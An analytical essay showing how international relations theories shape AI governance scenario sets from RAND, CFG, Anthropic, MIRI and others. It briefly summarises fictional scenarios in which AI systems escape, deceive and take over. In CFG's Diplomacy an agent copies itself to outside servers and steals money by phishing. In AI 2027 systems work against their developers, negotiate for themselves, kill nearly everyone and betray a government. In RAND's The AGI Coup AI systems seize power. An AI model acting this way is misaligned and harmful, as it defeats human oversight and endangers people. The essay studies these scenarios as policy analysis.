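# International relations theory in AI governance scenarios: finding the assumptions, testing them and stating them

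## What a coordination axis is, and the three theories behind it

International relations theory is the branch of political science that tries to explain why states arm, fight, trade and sign treaties. Scenario planning is a method for preparing for a future that nobody can forecast, in which planners write several alternative futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. A scenario set is a group of these futures published together and meant to cover the range worth planning for. Planning for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) involves both subjects, because a good deal could depend on whether governments restrain AI together or race each other to build it. Scenario sets about AI therefore usually include a scale for how far states coordinate.

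Suppose three analysts draw that scale, with "least coordination" on the left and "most coordination" on the right, and each has to say what the two ends stand for. A realist, who thinks that states compete for security or power and put little trust in agreements, puts a war between the United States and China on the left and a tense truce on the right, with both sides holding back because each expects that an attack would do it more harm than good. A liberal institutionalist, who thinks that institutions can keep self-interested states cooperating, puts an unregulated race on the left and a treaty whose inspectors visit data centres on the right. A constructivist, who thinks that shared ideas shape what states want and whom they fear, puts enmity on the left and a shared taboo on the right, such as one under which no government would seriously consider letting a machine decide to launch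 nuclear weapons.

The three lines have identical labels, yet the realist's best case would sit well short of the right end of either of the other two. The analysts differ in their theoretical priors, the beliefs about how international politics works that they held before writing any scenario and that determined which futures they counted as plausible. Analysts seldom write these beliefs down, perhaps because they seem to the people who hold them like good sense about what could happen.

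### How two axes make four scenarios

A scenario axis is an uncertainty with two or more named ends that planners use to generate futures. It is a coordination axis when the uncertainty is how far states will act together to restrain or govern AI.

The most common way to turn axes into scenarios is the two-by-two matrix. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), sets out the procedure. Workshop participants first list things that are both important and very uncertain, ideally ten or more. They write each one as a continuum between two opposite outcomes, which are "just the extremes of the uncertainty" and need not be good or bad. They then sort the continua into two clusters that should be independent of each other, and draw one overarching axis from each. In a GO-Science project on how British society might reach net zero emissions,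 one axis ran from low to high growth and technological progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and institutional trust. Crossing the two gave four futures, which GO-Science named Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society.

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, trace the method to Pierre Wack's work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, and credit Peter Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* with making it popular. They count more than two dozen ways of developing scenarios and regret that most practitioners know only this one.

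A coordination axis that runs from L (least coordination) to M (most), crossed with the pace of AI progress (slow or fast), gives four scenarios: L-slow, L-fast, M-slow and M-fast. Each contains either L or M because the method builds scenarios from the ends of the axes. None of them includes a future in which states coordinate more than M, so a ministry that tests its policy against all four never tests it against that future.

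| Analyst | Ends of the axis | What none of the four scenarios describes |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | War; tense truce | An inspected treaty, or a taboo |
| Liberal institutionalist | Race; inspected treaty | War between great powers, or restraint that needs no inspectors |
| Constructivist | Enmity; shared taboo | A working bargain between states that still regard each other as enemies |

Adding more axes would not fix this. Bishop and colleagues treat the two-by-two matrix as a special case of morphological analysis, in which planners list any number of uncertainties as columns, put several alternatives in each, and pick one alternative from every column. Five columns with three alternatives each already give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The extra columns help with a different weakness, that two dimensions hardly ever capture what is uncertain about the future. But an outcome that nobody entered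 in the coordination column is missing from all 243 combinations. Bishop and colleagues also note that methods of this family can miss novel developments that people do not currently regard as uncertain. A realist who thinks a treaty is impossible does not regard it as uncertain, so these methods can miss it.

Futurists have noticed the problem in general terms. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, report the criticism that the axes method produces a "flatland" of futures, in which the worldviews people already hold go largely unexamined. Drawing the axis together may not expose a group's disagreements either. *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) draws on two years of observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. It reports three different understandings of what the axes were for, called "backbone", "building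 scaffold" and "foundation", and finds that the axes did not align people's perspectives in the way textbooks suggest. The study covers only one institute, which works on spatial planning, but it makes it plausible that our three analysts could leave a workshop having agreed on the words "least" and "most" and nothing else.

### Anarchy, the common starting point

The three theories disagree more about the effects of anarchy than about its existence. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 revision guide* on structural realism notes that realists do not mean "chaos" by the word. A company whose supplier breaks a contract can go to court, and the court can seize the supplier's assets. A government whose rival secretly trains a prohibited AI system can complain, retaliate or put up with it, but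 no world court will enforce the ban. Each theory is largely an account of how states respond to this lack of enforcement.

### Realism

Earlier, "classical" realists traced conflict to a will to power in human nature. Structural realists think the situation states are in is enough to explain it. Kenneth Waltz wrote the main statement of structural realism, which John Mearsheimer's essay *Reckless States and Realism* reduces to two assumptions: states are the key actors and live under anarchy, and their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduces from these that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than potential rivals, because a modest advantage gives them the best chance of surviving, though it doesn't guarantee survival.

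Two further premises, both listed in the Oxford University Press guide, explain why this makes for such hard politics. All states have some capacity to attack, and no state can be certain what another intends. A government that believes its neighbour is peaceful may be right today and wrong after the next change of leader, and if it is wrong, it has no higher authority to turn to for help. States in this position must rely on themselves, which realists call self-help.

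Realists disagree about how much power is enough for a state. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, describes one camp as "satisficers", who think that states struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure, and the other as maximisers, who think that states continue until they achieve something like hegemony. The satisficers are defensive realists, and the maximisers, led by Mearsheimer, are offensive realists. *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder, 2002) summarises his view as one in which states wage a power struggle without limit, constantly seeking more power in order to be safer.

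Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser are on the defensive side. Jervis is best known for his work on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure, so both arm even though neither wants to attack. He argued that the dilemma's severity varies with circumstances. In his mid-1990s article "Realists as Optimists", Glaser argued that cooperation can be a form of self-help, because a state that cares only about its own safety should want an agreed limit on arms if an arms race would leave it less safe.

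Realists allow for agreements, but expect them to last only as long as they suit the states with the power to break them, and to reflect the distribution of power. In a set of AI scenarios, an offensive realist's coordination axis would run from great-power war to mutual deterrence, in which each side keeps a truce while looking for a way to get ahead. Glaser's version of realism would extend the cooperative end somewhat, to include narrow limits on particular weapons or uses that each side would observe for its own protection. Neither axis would include an international agency with authority over the great powers' AI programmes.

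In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz accepts that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it contemplated have changed. For realism, the relevant condition is anarchy, the absence of an authority above states. By that reasoning, advanced AI, however powerful, would not change a realist's view of the ends of the axis unless it brought about such an authority.

### Relative and absolute gains

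Much of the disagreement between realists and liberal institutionalists is about how a state measures what it gets from a deal. It can look at its absolute gain, which is what it gains regardless of what others gain, or at its relative gain, which is what it gains compared with a rival.

Say that states A and B could pool the results of their AI safety tests, and that this would be worth 3 units a year to A and 5 to B. If both count absolute gains, both sign, since 3 and 5 are each better than nothing. If A counts relative gains, it sees that B would pull 2 units further ahead every year, and that B could spend the difference on weapons. Joseph Grieco, a realist critic of the institutionalists, wrote this down in 1988 as

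U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. For A the pooling deal is worth 3 − 2k. With k at 0.5 that comes to 2, and A signs. With k at 2 it comes to −1, and A refuses a deal that would have made it better off. The turning point is k = 1.5. B could also rescue the deal by handing over 1 unit, so that each side gets 4. The gap is then zero, and k no longer matters.

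An author who expects AI treaties to fail over relative gains must therefore assume that k is high and that no side payment would close the gap. The value of k presumably also differs from one subject to another. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the zero-sum logic apparent in military AI may apply less to civilian uses, where rules could leave everybody better off. A single coordination axis for AI as a whole hides that difference.

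### Liberal institutionalism

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the standard source for liberal institutionalism. Keohane accepts the realist premises that states are self-interested and that no authority above them enforces their promises. He argues that such states often have interests in common and still fail to act on them, and that the reasons for this failure are specific enough to address.

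Tallberg and colleagues name the main barriers to cooperation in this line of work. One side knows things the other does not, neither side can make its promises credible, and negotiating each deal from scratch takes time and money. For example, two governments might both prefer slowing down a dangerous line of AI research to racing through it. Each would stop if it could be sure the other had stopped. But neither can see into the other's laboratories, so both carry on, and anarchy leads them to an outcome neither wanted, even though neither sought dominance.

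On this view, an institution is a way to remove such barriers. Inspectors supply the missing information. Because meetings are regular, a government that cheats this year will face the same partners next year with a worse reputation. Standing rules save the parties from bargaining over everything again. Burton's *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* adds consultation and mediation to what international institutions could offer on AI. Scholars in this tradition also expect an institution's design to depend on the problem it addresses, including how many states take part and how uncertain they are.

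For institutionalists, then, agreements hold when states share an interest in the result and can detect cheating early enough to respond. The left end of the institutionalist's axis is therefore a race in which states miss gains they could have had by cooperating, which is the failure the theory was built to explain. The right end is a treaty with inspections, or an agency that runs them. The theory doesn't rule out a great-power war, and a careful institutionalist might add one. But the theory's reasoning doesn't lead to war by itself, so an author who simply follows it can leave war out without noticing.

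### Constructivism

Realists and institutionalists both take what states want as given. In his 1992 article "Anarchy Is What States Make of It", Alexander Wendt objects that this leaves out how those wants form. He argues that self-help does not follow from the absence of a world government alone. States learned to treat each other as threats through their interactions, and states with a different history might have learned something else.

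Wendt's best-known illustration is that the United States worries less about five hundred British nuclear warheads than about five North Korean ones. A count of warheads would predict the reverse, so material power alone cannot explain the difference. Wendt explains it by what each state takes the other to be. In his later book *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he described three forms of anarchy. No authority stands above the states in any of them, but the states may be enemies, rivals or friends. Enemies do not recognise each other's right to exist. Rivals do, though they may still fight over territory or advantage. Friends settle their disputes without war and help each other against outsiders. A constructivist would say that k in Grieco's formula depends on who the partner is, and would want to know how it came to be high or low.

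Constructivists hold that what states want depends on who they think they are and on which conduct they regard as normal or shameful. They need not deny that governments fear punishment or like profit, so they can accept that agreements may hold for the reasons a realist or an institutionalist would give. But they expect agreements to hold most firmly when governments no longer consider breaking them. Tallberg and colleagues cite research on how campaigners promote new norms and how international organisations teach them to states, and comparative research that already finds considerable convergence between countries' ethical standards for AI.

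Wendt's constructivist axis therefore runs from enmity, in which each side sees the other's AI programme as a threat to its existence, to a taboo that states observe with little need for inspectors. States' goals change along this axis, whereas on the realist and institutionalist axes only their circumstances change. A scenario writer using Wendt's axis has to explain how the goals changed, while a realist can leave states' motives alone and change the balance of power.

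### Power, interests and ideas

Few scholars now work strictly within one school. Tallberg and colleagues, who set out a research agenda for the global governance of AI, group explanations by whether they emphasise power, interests or ideas. These are conventionally associated with realism, liberalism and constructivism respectively, but Tallberg and colleagues, like much of the discipline today, prefer to use them to explain particular phenomena without committing to one paradigm. They ask how rivalry between the United States, China and the European Union affects where and how regulation happens (power), which states would gain from common rules and what kind of problem the rules must solve (interests), and what norms governments bring to the issue and who promotes those norms (ideas). Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, reports a similar conclusion from a book by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi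 Marwala on AI and international relations theories: no single paradigm captures everything that AI implies for war, trade and order, so scholars should combine them, a practice known as analytical eclecticism.

The grouping suits a coordination axis well because an analyst can ask all three kinds of question about the same end. For the inspected treaty, the analyst can ask which states could impose or wreck it, what each of them gains from it and what would follow from cheating, and whether their governments regard foreign inspectors as a normal part of security or as spies. An analyst who can answer only one of these questions has probably based that end of the axis on one theory.

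The two-by-two method builds scenarios only from the ends of an axis. If an eclectic author draws the longest axis, from the realist's war to the constructivist's taboo, the unregulated race and the inspected treaty both fall somewhere in the middle, so no scenario describes them. To include those futures, the author has to give the axis more than two named positions, or choose two ends and say which theory they came from.

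## How to read a published scenario set for its theory of world politics

Readers of a published scenario set usually have to work out which theory the ends of its axes came from. The outcomes alone are a poor guide, because a realist and an institutionalist could each write a scenario in which a treaty on AI collapses. The realist's treaty would collapse because one signatory saw a chance to get ahead, and the institutionalist's because neither side could check what the other was doing. The reasons for an outcome are a better guide, and they tend to be in parts of the document that people skip, such as axis definitions, notes on method and lists of discarded options.

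### Six questions to put to a set

1. What are the axes, and what are their ends? The axis definitions usually answer this, and the notes on method may list variables and combinations that the authors discarded. Where coordination is an axis, see whether its cooperative end is a tense truce (realism), an inspected treaty (liberal institutionalism) or a shared taboo (constructivism). Where coordination isn't an axis, find out where cooperation went. Authors may treat it as a by-product of the technology, as a policy that governments can simply choose, or as something that a strong state extracts from a weaker one.

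2. Do the authors measure relative or joint gains? Column headings and definitions of success are the places to look. A realist will tend to record how one state stands against a rival. An institutionalist needs room for futures in which rivals both do well, or both do badly. A set that counts an ally's gain as good news and a rival's as bad news contains at least a trace of constructivism.

3. What makes an agreement hold or fail? Read the most cooperative scenario and look for the cause of its success or breakdown. Shifts in power point to realism, and success or failure in detecting cheating points to institutionalism. If governments have simply stopped wanting the forbidden thing, the author is thinking like a constructivist. Historical analogies help here, because authors pick them to make a mechanism plausible.

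4. Who can act? Go through the narrative and note the subjects of the verbs. If nearly all of them are "the United States" or "China", the author is working with whole states, as structural realists do. Firms, legislatures and international agencies that alter the outcome suggest a liberal theory. Campaigners or scientists who alter what governments regard as acceptable suggest a constructivist one.

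5. Can a state's aims change? Compare what each government wants at the beginning with what it wants at the end. Signing a treaty after an accident is not enough, since a government may want exactly what it wanted before and have learned that one way of getting it is dangerous. Constructivism needs a government that comes to see its rival, or itself, differently. A "no" here counts against constructivism but does not help to choose between the other two theories.

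6. What does a technological lead do? Scenario names and analogies are often revealing on this point. If the lead brings order, the author may be relying on hegemonic stability theory, the claim that one dominant state makes an open, orderly international system more likely. If it brings arming or war, the reasoning is closer to realism, or to power transition theory, the claim that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state approaches or overtakes the dominant one. An institutionalist would want to know whether common rules bind the leader too.

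Few scenario sets will fit one theory on all six questions, so it is better to record the answer to each question, with the passage that supports it, than to label a whole set "realist".

### RAND's eight AGI futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. The futures vary along two axes, how centralised AGI development is and who ends up with more power. They wrote the paper at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, which funded it from donations and its own income. The paper is meant for US policymakers.

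| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The scenarios have no axis for coordination, and the row labels leave little room for it. In their discussion of centralisation, Pavel and colleagues allow that actors who share research could set up a formal coalition or collaborate openly. But the label on the decentralised row describes actors racing, and the other row has a single leader, so rivals who build AGI together fit in neither. The only future with an agreement between the United States and China is The Corked Bottle, which is in the column where nobody completes AGI.

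The column definitions explicitly refer to relative gains. The first column covers "a relative increase in U.S. national power", and the second covers the same for adversaries. In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States keeps rough economic and military parity with China, and both countries build AGI of about equal quality. Pavel and colleagues still place the scenario in the adversaries' column, because the United States used to have a clear edge and has lost it. Someone counting absolute gains would ask how much richer or safer each country had become.

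They also considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power, but gave it no column of its own. They reasoned that such empowerment "often tends to favor one side", so they covered it, to varying degrees, within the two columns in which one side gains. Under this scheme, the earlier deal that was worth 3 units a year to one state and 5 to the other would go into the second state's column, and the first state's 3 units would not be shown. Even the outcome in which both sides gain is a relative gain, because the two countries together gain power over the rest of the world. None of the outcomes they considered for a column was one in which AGI leaves everybody better off.

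The Corked Bottle begins with an AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure. Governments respond with a treaty that limits AGI development and lets international monitors into data centres. The United States and China both sign, but both secretly continue development at a slower pace. Pavel and colleagues give an institutionalist explanation and a realist one. The institutionalist explanation is that monitoring is patchy, which implies that better monitoring would help. The realist explanation assumes that the technology leaves "the fundamental geopolitical rivalry" unaltered and that neither side will give up a possible advantage. Their main analogy is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of the 1980s, and they stress that both superpowers kept developing weapons while negotiating arms control. An institutionalist could cite the same treaty for its on-site inspections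 and for the missiles that both sides destroyed.

The Corked Bottle used to be more hopeful. The appendices to the RAND report contain an earlier group of scenarios that the researchers showed to their interviewees. In the interview script, The Corked Bottle came under the heading "Governance Wins" and described a world that halts AGI because the risks seem too great. The same heading included New Renaissance, in which humanity keeps AGI in check and enjoys an age of discovery. After the interviews and further reading, the researchers dropped New Renaissance and changed The Corked Bottle into a treaty that both great powers evade. An older RAND set, in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), included a worldwide consortium of governments, companies and universities that tests AI systems jointly. The consortium also has no clear counterpart among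 the eight scenarios.

The answer to "who can act?" is the least realist of the six. In The Wild Frontier, companies, criminals and political radicals get hold of AGI and wear states down. In The AGI Coup, a coalition of AI systems becomes the dominant power in world politics. But China and the United States mostly appear as single actors, each with one fear and one plan, and their aims towards each other stay the same throughout the set.

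A lead in developing AGI has opposite effects in different scenarios. In The New '90s, it puts the United States in a position like the one it held after the Cold War, able to decide who gets access to AGI. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, it frightens China's leaders into drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan. The analogy is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, when Japan expected to fall further behind. This is the logic of preventive war, which differs slightly from power transition theory's focus on a challenger that is catching up. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that a lead may not bring much advantage, since a country that copies quickly might get most of the benefit.

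Much of this scenario set leans towards realism. My best reading, which could easily be wrong, is that the researchers absorbed a common-sense realism from their sources rather than weighing the theories and choosing it. They held 26 interviews, primarily with AI experts, and warn that the scenarios may reflect those experts' focus on technical matters and any blind spots they had. They also call the subject "highly undertheorized", so they surveyed statements by industry, journalists and technologists alongside the academic literature. Several interviewees favoured a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, but many doubted that global governance was feasible.

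### Three sets that treat cooperation as a response or a result

Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Foreign Affairs. They want policymakers to bring hidden assumptions into the open, and offer three either-or questions for doing this. Will AI progress reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", impressive in some areas and weak in others? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier? The answers combine into eight possible worlds.

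The method is good at exposing assumptions about technology but less useful for assumptions about cooperation. None of the three axes is coordination, so no two worlds differ only in that respect. Cooperation comes up instead as an option within particular worlds. In World One, where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman consider a deal in which both countries limit development while safety work catches up. They expect it to be fragile because the countries distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify and breaking the deal is rewarding. World Three differs only in that copying is easy. There they think a deal might be more viable, since both governments would fear that terrorists or rogue states could obtain the technology. Verification and common interests are institutionalist concerns, although a realist could share the pessimism about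 World One.

Sullivan and Feldman define success mostly in relative terms. It includes American advantages over China, but also broad prosperity, democratic values among allies and help with problems such as public health. They treat China as one actor for planning purposes. Its strategy can change, and they expect it would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, but it would be reacting to a change in power, with the same aims as before. World Two is the most informative about what a lead does. In it, the United States stands alone at the frontier and must build a democratic order that other countries trust, a task Sullivan and Feldman compare with the one it faced in 1945. This is close to hegemonic stability theory, with an added concern for whether others accept the leader.

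The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office took a different view of cooperation at a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, attended by about thirty people, including security officials and AI researchers. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, builds the scenarios from three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how well people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. It lists international cooperation as the response to three of the five scenarios, from competition between two controllable superintelligences to a single superintelligence that nobody controls. Calling cooperation a response implies that governments can choose it, and that rivals could cooperate if they saw the need. An institutionalist would find this much easier to accept than a realist. Sullivan and Feldman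 also treat cooperation as an option, but they ask in each world how likely it is to last.

The two scenarios in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) differ, in effect, on one axis, the size of the American lead. Anthropic, a US company that develops AI models, asks US policymakers to tighten export controls on chips, act against Chinese laboratories that train models on the outputs of American ones, and support exports of American AI. It competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in whether policymakers agree. In the first scenario, they do these things and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, they do not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

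Neither scenario contains a treaty. In this set, an American lead makes it easier to obtain cooperation from Beijing. This focus on relative power looks like realism, but a structural realist would object to the emphasis on regime type. For Waltz, states under anarchy behave in similar ways whatever their governments are like. Anthropic argues that it matters a great deal whether democracies or authoritarian governments build the strongest systems, because the builders will shape the rules and norms. Norms therefore have a part in this set, but they follow from power, and China's ruling party has the same aims in both scenarios. Because the scenarios vary only the American lead, there is no future in which the two countries are level and strike a bargain, and none in which a large American lead provokes an attack.

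### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is for policymakers and gives the European Union a much larger part than the American sets do. Its five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, and each has two endings. CFG introduces them with two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or spread among competitors. Coordination is also a variable, but this introduction leaves it out.

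The separate account of the method gives a different picture. CFG started with 25 parameters and cut them to nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, allowing 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Two of the nine are about relations between states. One is an escalating rivalry, in which the American and Chinese governments both launch huge projects to outpace each other. The other is a binding safety agreement among at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, that restricts the most powerful models. Together, these two parameters do in effect give the set a coordination axis, with a treaty at its cooperative end.

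The combinations that a scenario set discards can reveal its assumptions. CFG threw out every combination in which the great powers race but AI has not yet automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not give AI such priority without the rapid gains from automation. This rule excludes races that start from a mistaken belief about what AI can do. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, Pavel and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive conflict whatever the systems can actually do. A constructivist would side with Pavel and colleagues, and so would many realists, because states can fear a rival without proof that it is a threat.

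CFG also considered a public backlash, defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress. It left backlash out of the nine because it saw it as an upstream cause that matters mainly by making a treaty or a halt to scaling more likely. This is a reasonable way to avoid double counting, but it means that a change in what people regard as acceptable, the constructivist's main route to a treaty, cannot define a scenario by itself.

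The stories do include public opinion, however. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000, mainly by phishing. The public is alarmed, governments hold a summit, and the United States and China agree to stop the release of stronger models. Both governments continue their own research because each fears that the other would otherwise come to dominate. The two endings differ largely for technical reasons. In Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect when an AI system is being deceptive, and dozens of states sign a treaty that provides for licences, on-site inspections and a 25 per cent tax on licensed companies. The members share the proceeds. In Unstable pause, safety research lags, nobody is sure that the monitoring devices in chips would work, and both governments move gradually back towards competition.

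In Arms race, too, the prospects for agreement depend heavily on whether states can check on each other. That is institutionalist reasoning, even though the ending Hot war, in which China invades Taiwan, would look realist if read alone. Before the invasion, China offers a pause in military AI, tied to its demands over Taiwan, and the American government refuses, saying it could not verify one. A baseline assumption for the whole scenario is that no country can tell what the others are training. CFG first assumed that the race would lead to acute conflict. It added the less violent ending, Multipolar world, after outside experts suggested that states might settle into lasting, wary competition.

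The wide range of actors includes presidents, security agencies, the European Commission, voters who refuse to use AI, and five American companies that by 2028 can put pressure on the EU. A lead in AI has different effects in different scenarios. In Big AI, the United States is far ahead, and China invests heavily but stops short of an all-out arms race because the systems are not militarily decisive. In Arms race, the prospect of an unassailable American advantage pushes China towards invasion.

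### AI 2027 and MIRI's four scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story for a general audience. It has no axes and follows one storyline to late 2027, when an American company finds signs that its best AI system is working against it. A small committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to slow down, and the story has a separate ending for each decision. Coordination between states therefore follows from a choice that a few Americans make.

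Washington and Beijing reach a deal in both endings, with their AI systems doing much of the negotiating. In the "race" ending, the systems bargain on their own behalf and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the American system is under control and the Chinese one betrays its government. Inspectors and reputations matter less than whether each government can trust its own negotiator, a problem that none of the three theories was designed for. The two governments watch their relative position closely for most of the story, and a lead gives the United States time to make its systems safer. China's aims change in the slowdown ending, but through an uprising that replaces its government, whereas constructivists have in mind something more like learning.

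The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards extinction as a likely result of building superintelligence, published its scenarios in May 2025 in a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher. They wrote for AI governance researchers and the US national security community. The four scenarios are strategies governments might follow. Off Switch and Halt, which Barnett and Scher favour, is an internationally coordinated stop to advanced AI development. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. In Light-Touch, governments continue roughly as they do today, and in Threat of Sabotage, states slow rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

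This comes closer to a coordination axis than anything in the American sets above. Unusually, two of the scenarios can slow AI down. Threat of Sabotage would do so through deterrence, as a realist would expect, and Off Switch and Halt would do so through institutions that monitor and restrict development. The measure of success is joint, because everybody loses if humanity dies out. Governments already want to survive, so a halt can work without changing their aims, but they do have to become convinced of the danger. Barnett and Scher consider a national project to gain a decisive lead unacceptably risky, partly because it could lead to war.

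### The answers side by side

| Set | Axes | Gains | What makes an agreement hold or fail | Who acts | Can aims change? | What a lead does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation; who gains power | Relative | Rivalry and patchy monitoring undermine it | States, firms, armed or criminal groups, AI systems | No | Gives the US primacy, or provokes attack |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence; ease of copying; whether China races | Mostly relative | Distrust undermines it; common fear of proliferation helps | Mostly two states, with US firms | Strategy can, aims hardly | Supports a US-led order, if others trust it |
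| Anthropic | Size of the US lead | Relative, between kinds of regime | US leverage | Governments and firms | No | Sets norms, deters and gives leverage |
| CFG | Speed and centralisation in front; rivalry and treaty among nine parameters | Both | Verification | States, firms, publics, agencies, AI systems | Priorities can, aims hardly | Leaves rivals wary, or provokes invasion |
| *AI 2027* | None; one fork | Mostly relative | Whether governments can trust their AI negotiators | Officials, company leaders, AI systems | Only with a new government | Buys time for safety |
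| MIRI | None; four strategies | Joint | Monitoring and common fear of catastrophe | Mostly states, some firms | Beliefs can, aims hardly | Tempts a state into a dangerous bid for control |

The answers in the fifth column vary the least. Governments in these scenario sets learn new facts, become frightened and change their plans, but hardly any of them stops seeing a rival as a rival. Constructivism is the theory used least in these sets.

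### How far to trust the coding

Two careful readers can fill in this table differently, most obviously for The Corked Bottle. A reader who puts most weight on the patchy monitoring will give an institutionalist answer to the third question, while one who puts most weight on the unaltered rivalry will give a realist one. It helps if two people code a set separately, noting the passage behind each answer, before comparing their tables. Where they still disagree, the scenario set probably leaves the point open, and the table should record both answers.

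A scenario set may leave out a future for practical reasons, even if that future is possible. CFG left out the case in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explains that misuse mattered more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not that the case was unlikely. Pavel and colleagues set out to describe extreme outcomes and say that they do not cover every possibility. It makes sense to check for reasons like these before attributing an omission to a theory. The RAND report's decision not to treat its fifth outcome separately can be attributed to a theory, because the stated reason, that joint gains tend to favour one side, is a claim about world politics.

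The audience also explains some choices. A document for American officials will naturally focus on what happens to the United States, and the same writers might measure gains quite differently in an academic article. Planners also tend to reserve axes for things their client can't control. This may be one reason Sullivan and Feldman put restraint among the policies and China's behaviour among the axes, since American willingness to make a deal is partly up to the officials who will read their work. But a deal also requires Beijing's willingness, which is as uncertain as its decision to race.

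Finally, the sets are not independent. CFG's list of outside experts includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*. It also includes Cass-Beggs, da Mota, and RAND's Jeff Alstott, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. If several of these sets leave out the same future, the omission may reflect the views of one circle of people rather than several separate judgments.

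## Checking whether a security dilemma is assumed or argued

In several of the published scenario sets, the United States and China are in a security dilemma: they race to build AI because each fears what the other would do with a lead. Fear does not always lead to a race, so an author who relies on it should be able to explain why it would with AI. The usual starting point is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which sets out the conditions that make the dilemma severe or mild.

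### How fear builds on itself

Jervis begins with states that are content with what they have but still arm, in case a neighbour turns hostile. Many of the things that make a state safer make its neighbours less safe. A person can put bars on their windows without threatening the people next door, but a British navy large enough to keep trade routes open also threatened Germany's trade and colonies.

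The neighbour arms in reply, and the first state misreads why. It knows that its own arms are for protection and assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it concludes that the neighbour, having nothing to fear, must be preparing to attack. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had any reason to fear the treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would have been evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. The neighbour makes the same mistake, and both states arm further.

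This spiral requires two states that would both accept the status quo. Jervis thinks British leaders made the opposite error in the 1930s, when they believed Hitler had only limited grievances and tried to satisfy him. If one government in a scenario is bent on domination, there may well be a race, but its rival is right to fear it, so there is no security dilemma in Jervis's sense.

### Jervis's two variables and four worlds

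Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends heavily on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. This depends partly on cost. Suppose a dollar of fortifications cancels out three dollars of tanks. A state whose neighbour spends $300 million on tanks can restore its safety for $100 million, each further reply is smaller than the last, and the arms race dies out. If the costs are reversed, each reply is larger than the last. The advantage also depends on whether striking first is better than waiting to be attacked, which matters most in a crisis, when a government that expects war must choose between the two.

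The other variable is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. For example, forts with fixed guns cannot be used to invade another country. Russia gave its railways a broader gauge than its neighbours', which hampered any army crossing the border in either direction. When states can tell the difference, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons that are most useful for attacking. But the distinction is often blurred. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

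Jervis combines the two variables into four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and are tempted to strike first. | A milder dilemma. Peaceful states can often find policies that suit them both. Most of history is closest to this. |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can show what they are and get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Aggressors give themselves away, and attacking rarely pays. |

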